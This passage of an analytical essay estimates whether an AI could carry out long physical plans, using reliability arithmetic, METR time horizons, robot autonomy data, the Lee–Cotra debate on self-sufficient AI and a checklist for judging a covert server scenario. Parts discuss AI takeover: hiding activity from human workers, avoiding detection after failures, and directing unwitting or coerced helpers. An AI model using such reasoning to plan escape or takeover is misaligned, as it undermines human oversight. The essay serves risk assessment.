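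Since then, AI has also reduced the trial and error needed to design proteins. The proteins Claude designed, for example, attached to all but one of their targets, although it took laboratory tests to find the one they missed. A protein that sticks to a target is still far simpler than a microscopic factory, which would also have to move, take instructions and build things. titotal divides Yudkowsky's scenario into five steps and is more than 99 per cent sure that an AI relying on calculation alone would fail to get at least one of them to work within the first few tries. titotal acknowledges that this figure is a guess. An AI would also probably choose an easier plan.

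### A thousand recipes

How long experiments take depends on how someone organises them. Suppose a chemist is looking for an additive that makes a resin harden. She has 1,000 candidates, exactly one of which works. Each test takes a day and ends in a pass or a fail.

If the additives don't interfere with each other, she can mix 500 of them into one batch. If the batch sets, the right additive is among those 500. If not, the right additive is among the others. Each day after that, she tests half of the remaining candidates. She needs about ten tests, because ten halvings can reduce 1,024 candidates to one. Under the limit Yudkowsky describes, nobody can expect to do better with pass-or-fail tests.

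If the additives do interfere, she has to test them one at a time, and each failure rules out only one. She will need about 500 tests on average and 999 at worst, because if 999 additives have failed, the thousandth must be the right one.

| Method | Longest search |
|---|---|
| One additive per test, one laboratory | 999 days |
| One additive per test, with results after an hour | 42 days |
| One additive per test, 100 laboratories | 10 days |
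| Half the remaining additives per test, one laboratory | 10 days |
| Mixed batches, ten laboratories at once | 1 day |

In the last row, the chemist numbers the additives in binary, which takes ten digits, and assigns one digit to each laboratory. Each laboratory tests a mixture of all the additives that have a 1 in its position. Reading each success as a 1 and each failure as a 0 gives the number of the right additive.

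Better reasoning can save time by producing a clever design like this or by picking the most promising candidates. Suppose the chemist, or an AI that has read the literature, chooses 50 additives and has a 90 per cent chance of including the right one. Testing those first, one at a time, cuts the average search from about 500 days to about 75. The saving disappears if the choice is no better than chance, so it matters whether an AI's confidence in its predictions matches their accuracy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test of this from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. An AI agent designs experiments to measure how a material conducts heat, using a simulator that may be wrong, and has to report how uncertain its answers are.

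Parallel work, like that of Ginkgo's robots, saves time but needs more equipment and staff. Extra laboratories don't help when each test depends on the result of the one before. If the resin needs ten one-day treatments, and nobody can choose the next until they see the effect of the last, the work takes ten days however many laboratories join in. If an AI has something to hide, each additional laboratory also adds people who might notice it.

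Better instruments can produce results sooner or in more detail. If the resin's hardness depended on the dose, the chemist could add each candidate at one of 32 doses and measure the hardness precisely enough to tell which dose had worked. That would leave about 31 candidates, and a second test would identify the right one.

All of these methods still require at least one test, and none makes the resin set faster. Testing directly whether it will last five years outdoors takes five years. Engineers often heat samples to age them faster. By a common rule of thumb, reactions double in speed with every 10°C, so 40 degrees of extra heat would compress five years into less than four months. However, heat may cause damage that would never occur outdoors, or miss damage from frost and sunlight, and engineers can only check this against samples that have spent years outside. None of these methods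 helps if the right additive isn't among the 1,000.

### Plans that need no discovery

Many harmful plans would use only methods that already work, and Kelly's argument doesn't apply to them. Nintil limits its scenarios to such plans by assuming that advanced nanotechnology is impossible and that no remaining scientific breakthroughs would empower an AI. Its examples of what people have already done include ransom attacks in 2021, in which a meat company paid $11 million and an American pipeline operator paid $5 million. The beginners in Active Site's trial also used established techniques, so something other than a need for discoveries held them back.

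A plan that depends on a microscopic factory or a new source of energy does need discoveries, so Kelly's argument applies in full. It applies partly to new machines that use known physics. Nintil quotes the writer Curtis Yarvin, who points out that rocket engineers still need test stands even though they know the relevant laws. According to Nintil, it is reasonable to expect this to continue, but not certain that it will.

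The first atomic bombs show how much the need for full tests can vary within one project. Calculations and smaller experiments made the physicists at Los Alamos confident enough in their uranium design that the United States used it on Hiroshima without a full test. The plutonium bomb needed a precisely timed inward explosion, so they tested one in the New Mexico desert first.

Even an attack by software may need a physical rehearsal. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges by changing their speed. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested it on centrifuges of the same type. The physics of centrifuges was in textbooks, but the attackers still needed to know how that type would respond to the changes in speed.

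## Estimating whether a long physical plan would succeed

Rehearsing on real centrifuges makes one step of a plan more likely to work. Most physical plans have dozens of steps, though, so a planner that is fairly reliable at each one can still be likely to fail overall. Its chances depend largely on whether it notices when a step fails and can try again.

### From one step to fifty

Suppose a plan has n steps, each step works with probability p, and the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that they all work is

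chance of success = pⁿ

For 50 steps that each work 98 per cent of the time, this is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent.

The formula treats any failure as the end of the plan. In practice, a fitter who strips a thread usually notices and starts again. If someone notices a share d of the failures and can repeat a failed step once, each step works with probability

p + (1 − p) × d × p

The term after the plus sign is the chance of failing, noticing the failure and succeeding on the second try. If people notice every failure, d is 1, each step works 99.96 per cent of the time, and the whole plan works 98 per cent of the time. If they notice only four failures in five, the whole plan works 81 per cent of the time.

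| Success rate of each step | 50 steps, no retries | One retry, four failures in five noticed | One retry, every failure noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 2% | 13% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 24% | 61% |
| 98% | 36% | 81% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The best measured robot policies belong in the upper half of this table. With π0.7's success rate of 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks, a 50-step plan would need many retries, and something would have to detect each failure. Language models have been unreliable at detecting failures, as in the butter-delivery test.

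Small tests can't show which row applies. A robot with a true success rate of 90 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten trials without a failure, so ten successes don't reliably distinguish it from a robot with a rate of 98 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at least 98 per cent, a tester needs about 150 successes in a row.

### When one failure makes another likely

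The outcomes of different steps are usually correlated. If the same person does all the work, for example, a good worker will tend to succeed at every step and a bad one to fail repeatedly. In the extreme case, 98 workers in 100 can do all 50 steps and the other two can't do any. Each step still succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and so does the whole plan.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a less extreme example from software. On tasks that would take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so its average was close to 50 per cent. One retry would raise that to 75 per cent if the model had an even chance on every task, but to only 58 per cent if it had an even chance on just the mixed third, because retrying doesn't help with a task the model always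 fails.

An AI that knew which tasks it could do might build its plan from those and pay people to do the rest. Multiplying its average success rates would then greatly underestimate the plan's chance of success. If the AI did not know which tasks it could do, it would waste retries on ones it couldn't.

Retries also fail when the cause of the first failure is still there. If an AI tells a fitter to use the torque for dry threads when the threads are oily, a replacement bolt may stretch like the first. Suppose that in the 50-step plan, where each step has a 98 per cent chance of success, people notice four failures in five but repeating a failed step works only half the time. The plan then succeeds 55 per cent of the time instead of 81.

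### Steps with only one chance

Now suppose that people notice every failure and can retry 47 of the 50 steps, with a retry working 98 per cent of the time, but have only one chance at the other three. The plan fails about 8 per cent of the time, and those three steps account for roughly three-quarters of the risk. Someone judging a plan should therefore look first for steps that use up something irreplaceable, destroy what they work on or take too long to repeat.

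A step may also be unrepeatable because failure gives the plan away, and retrying then can't fully make up for unreliability. Suppose an AI can repeat every step as often as it likes, but each failure has a 10 per cent chance of alerting someone who stops it. If each attempt works 98 per cent of the time, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of finishing all 50 steps. If each attempt works 80 per cent of the time, it would need to get through about 12 failures, and its chance of finishing falls to 29 per cent.

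The situation is very different for people who can fail in private. A low success rate is reassuring only if few people will try, or if failure stops them from trying again. In Active Site's trial, about 5 per cent of the beginners with access to AI completed all three tasks. If 14 such people worked separately and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be slightly more than half.

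### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure how long a task an AI can complete. For most tasks in its collection, METR pays skilled people to do the task and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts how often a model will succeed at tasks of a given length. The model's 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success four times in five. The curve has this form:

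success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ᵇ)

- t is the time the task takes a person.
- H is the model's 50 per cent horizon.
- b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

An imaginary model with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours and an 80 per cent horizon of two hours would have a b of about 0.86. On the same curve, it would reach 98 per cent reliability only on tasks that take a person about six and a half minutes or less. A model with a ten-hour 50 per cent horizon might therefore be too unreliable for a chain of ten-minute steps. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* similarly gives reliability as one reason why short tasks can remain unautomated.

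The six and a half minutes is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish horizons at such high success rates. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, one of its main developers says that some work is worth giving to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time (METR, 2026). But measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and if even 2 per cent of the tasks were faulty, every model would appear to have a horizon of zero. Even the 50 per cent estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gave 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

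METR's time horizons are based mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. These tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually check. The horizons do not measure physical skill or how long an AI can work alone. According to the note, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because their vision was poor, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

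*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because models had become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. These improvements correspond to a higher p and a higher d in the arithmetic above. No one has shown that the coffee horizon will also double every seven months, but if it did, it would reach eight hours in about four and a half years. METR has found exponential growth in several other fields, but in its 2025 comparison, Tesla's driver-assistance software, the most physical of the systems, improved much more slowly than models did at software.

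Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AIs than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

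In May 2026, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tests include longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Much of a physical plan is similarly open-ended, since a program can't check whether a site is suitable or a supplier is honest.

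In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI to argue that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, even at a computer. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Real computer tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and physical work is messier than both.

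### Robots left to work alone

A more useful measure for a robot is how long it works before someone has to step in. Companies seldom publish this, and the figures they do publish come from their own operations.

In November 2025, the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in about 1,250 hours of running time. Its targets were more than 99 per cent correct placement and no human interventions in a shift. At that pace, a robot handles about 720 parts in a ten-hour shift and could misplace seven of them and still meet the placement target. To avoid any intervention, it would have to correct those seven errors itself. This was one of the easiest kinds of job to make reliable, because the same few parts arrived at the same place all day. In the same month, Physical Intelligence said that one of its models had made espresso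 for 13 hours.

Driverless cars operate in a less predictable environment. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants advise a car when it can't resolve a situation. The ratio leaves out the people who clean, charge and repair the cars or collect them after a breakdown, so it understates how much human work the fleet needs.

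Lee, the journalist who gave five reasons for calm about AI in 2014, has since reported on delivery robots and driverless cars. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he recalls visiting Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots carry lunches across a university campus. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later, the company is much bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee is not sure why, but he suspects that repairs and human help cost too much.

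He also points out that driverless cars could handle about 99 per cent of situations ten years ago, yet nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. In a 50-step plan without retries, the same improvement at each step would raise the plan's chance of success from 61 to 99.5 per cent. A system that demonstrates 99 per cent reliability may therefore look almost finished when most of the work on reliability remains.

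### Who has to keep helping

How much a plan depends on people varies with its goal. The "brain in a vat" objection hardly applies to an AI that steals money or disables a company's computers, because it can do the harm through software alone. The AI still needs electricity, but people have their own reasons for keeping the power on, and it may need power for only a few hours.

Other harm requires people or existing machines to carry out physical steps, so the AI depends on them until the plan is finished. Claims about unwritten knowledge and correcting errors matter most for these plans, as does the reliability of each step.

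The most demanding goal is survival after people stop helping. An AI that killed everyone, or that people united against, would lose its repair crews. Lee argues that software that got rid of people would therefore soon shut down. A reader commenting on his newsletter, Understanding AI, quotes him as saying that few if any robots had the dexterity to mend overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks and replace failing servers.

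How soon an AI would stop running depends on which part fails. Meta reported in 2024 that a cluster of 16,384 graphics chips training Llama 3 stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and traced 148 of the stoppages to faulty chips. Even if all those chips were ruined, at that rate the cluster would lose about 6 per cent of its chips in a year and could run for years at reduced capacity. But a power cut would stop it as soon as the batteries and backup fuel ran out, so the power lines Lee mentions are a more urgent problem for an AI than the servers.

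One reply is that people may keep helping the AI. In the same thread, a reader pointed out that workers in Amazon's warehouses already pick and pack items according to a computer's instructions, and that drivers follow directions from Google Maps. An AI that took over those systems could direct millions of people who had no idea anything had changed. Lee thought these were good examples, but had trouble seeing how traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones would lead to control of the world.

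He was no more convinced by Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes that AIs could build an army. An AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers would still need permits for its factories, he argued, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were making. Building on a remote island would first require ports and airports, and governments would notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops could produce rifles but not the heavy weapons needed to win a world war.

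Lee's objections work well against an AI that has to build an army in secret, but less well against one that already runs things people depend on. After a takeover, engineers might keep power stations running because hospitals and water pumps need electricity as much as data centres do. Lee accepts that putting AI in charge of everything would be dangerous, and wants people to keep control of weapons and essential infrastructure. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical work.

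Lee's argument gives an AI a reason not to kill everyone, but it doesn't show that the AI would be unable to. A system that did not value its own survival, or misjudged how long it could last, might still cause a catastrophe, as might people using AI to attack others.

### Doing without people altogether

The other reply to Lee is that robots will take over the work. Cotra calls a group of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to maintain their power supply and buildings. To grow for long, they would also have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon, make chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Eventually they would need new science to replace resources that ran out.

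Whether a long physical plan would succeed depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI capable of running a power station would still struggle to do so if people had never given it robots there. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

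Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether robots are limited more by their brains or their bodies. Cotra thinks brains are the bigger limit, and says makers already produce about 10,000 humanoids a year that aren't very useful yet. Lee thinks the hands are crude and the machines wear out too fast. Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test gives Lee some support. Human operators controlling the robot failed about a fifth of the time, and most of those failures must have come from the arms, the controls or a lack of practice with them.

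Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because it depends on thousands of workers who each know which settings prevent which problems on a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this know-how by then, because automating the work is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. If Lee is right, people who have bodies but lack the specific experience would struggle too. His example therefore supports the need for experience in a particular trade, which an AI could gain through instruments in a working factory, but not the need for a body.

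In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought estimate how fast robots could multiply. They expect AI to direct human workers first, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They then expect robots to replace the workers, and estimate that fully automatic factories using today's physical technology could double in number about once a year.

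Binder (2026) reaches a similar figure in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using official US tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An economy that could manufacture its own workers could reinvest nearly everything it made, and with 2017 production methods its output could double roughly every year. Allowing for construction delays, it would still double in well under two years. Robots make up so little of the total cost that the result barely changes if they and their computer chips cost ten times as much.

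These calculations assume an AI that can already do all human cognitive work, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. He also assumes that such an AI could do physical work with fairly simple machinery, which is much of what the objection disputes. The tables estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow, without showing that full automation is possible. Binder expects that even if a suitable AI arrived today, total production would take several years to double, because the automatic factories don't exist yet.

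Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since people freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. That works only while people cooperate. An AI trying to survive without them could fail because of the remaining tasks, even if it did all the others well. For example, if no robot can repair a certain pump, the chip factory that needs it closes when the last spare wears out.

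The number of people an AI needs is therefore more informative than the percentage of work it has automated. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now support the world's AI systems, and she wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could get by with a small group of willing or coerced helpers. She imagines them wearing cameras and earpieces while the AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks an AI could run a society this way at least a decade before it could do without people, but that it would need tens of millions of them, because every mine and every stretch of cable must have someone nearby for when a machine gets stuck.

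The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, close to Cotra's figure. Lee thinks full replacement would take between 100 million and a billion robots. The table shows how long production would take to reach those totals if it started at 10,000 a year and no robots wore out.

| Growth in yearly production | 10 million robots | 100 million | 1 billion |
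|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | about 10 years | about 13 years | about 17 years |
| Triples every year | about 7 years | about 9 years | about 11 years |

Cotra's ten-year forecast thus requires roughly a tripling every year if Lee's lower number is right and humanoids do all the work. Several things could shorten the time needed. Many jobs suit a fixed arm better than a humanoid, and factories worldwide installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The world also makes around 90 million motor vehicles a year, and Binder notes that humanoids use similar parts, so manufacturers could convert car plants. He calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. That would be a strong incentive, but the calculation assumes the robot is as good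 as the worker and rarely breaks down.

Lee's worry about repairs can be put in numbers too. Suppose a robot works for 168 hours (a week) between breakdowns. If each repair takes 20 hours of robot labour, including making the spare part and its materials, about an eighth of the robots' working time goes on repairs. If each repair takes more than 168 hours, the robots can't keep up and their numbers shrink, no matter how many there are at the start. Nobody seems to have published a figure for the total labour per repair, which would be more informative than the number of robots sold.

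### A checklist for a proposed scenario

Suppose someone claims that an AI could secretly set up its own servers in a rented warehouse and run them for a year. These questions help to judge that claim and claims about more dangerous plans.

1. What are the physical steps? "Set up the servers" has to become a list that includes finding enough power, wiring the building, installing the machines, cooling them and replacing parts. Each step should be small enough that someone could say whether it had worked.

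2. Who or what performs each step? An electrician brings skill that the AI doesn't need to have, while a casual worker may need every detail. If a robot does the step, the robot has to exist, be available and suit the building. The list should also include whoever signs the lease.

3. What success rate has anyone measured for that performer, on that kind of task, in similar conditions? A rate from a software benchmark doesn't apply to wiring. Where nobody has measured a rate, a range is more honest than a guess. If the plan has 12 independent steps that each work between 90 and 99 per cent of the time, all 12 work somewhere between 28 and 89 per cent of the time.

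4. Would anyone notice a failure in time to correct it, and would the AI hear about it? A tripped circuit breaker is obvious. A loose connection can heat up for weeks before it starts a fire, unless somebody has thought to check it with a thermal camera.

5. Could the step be repeated, and what would another attempt cost? The electrician can redo the wiring before the power goes on. Nobody can undo a fire, or the landlord's call to the police when he sees what is in his warehouse.
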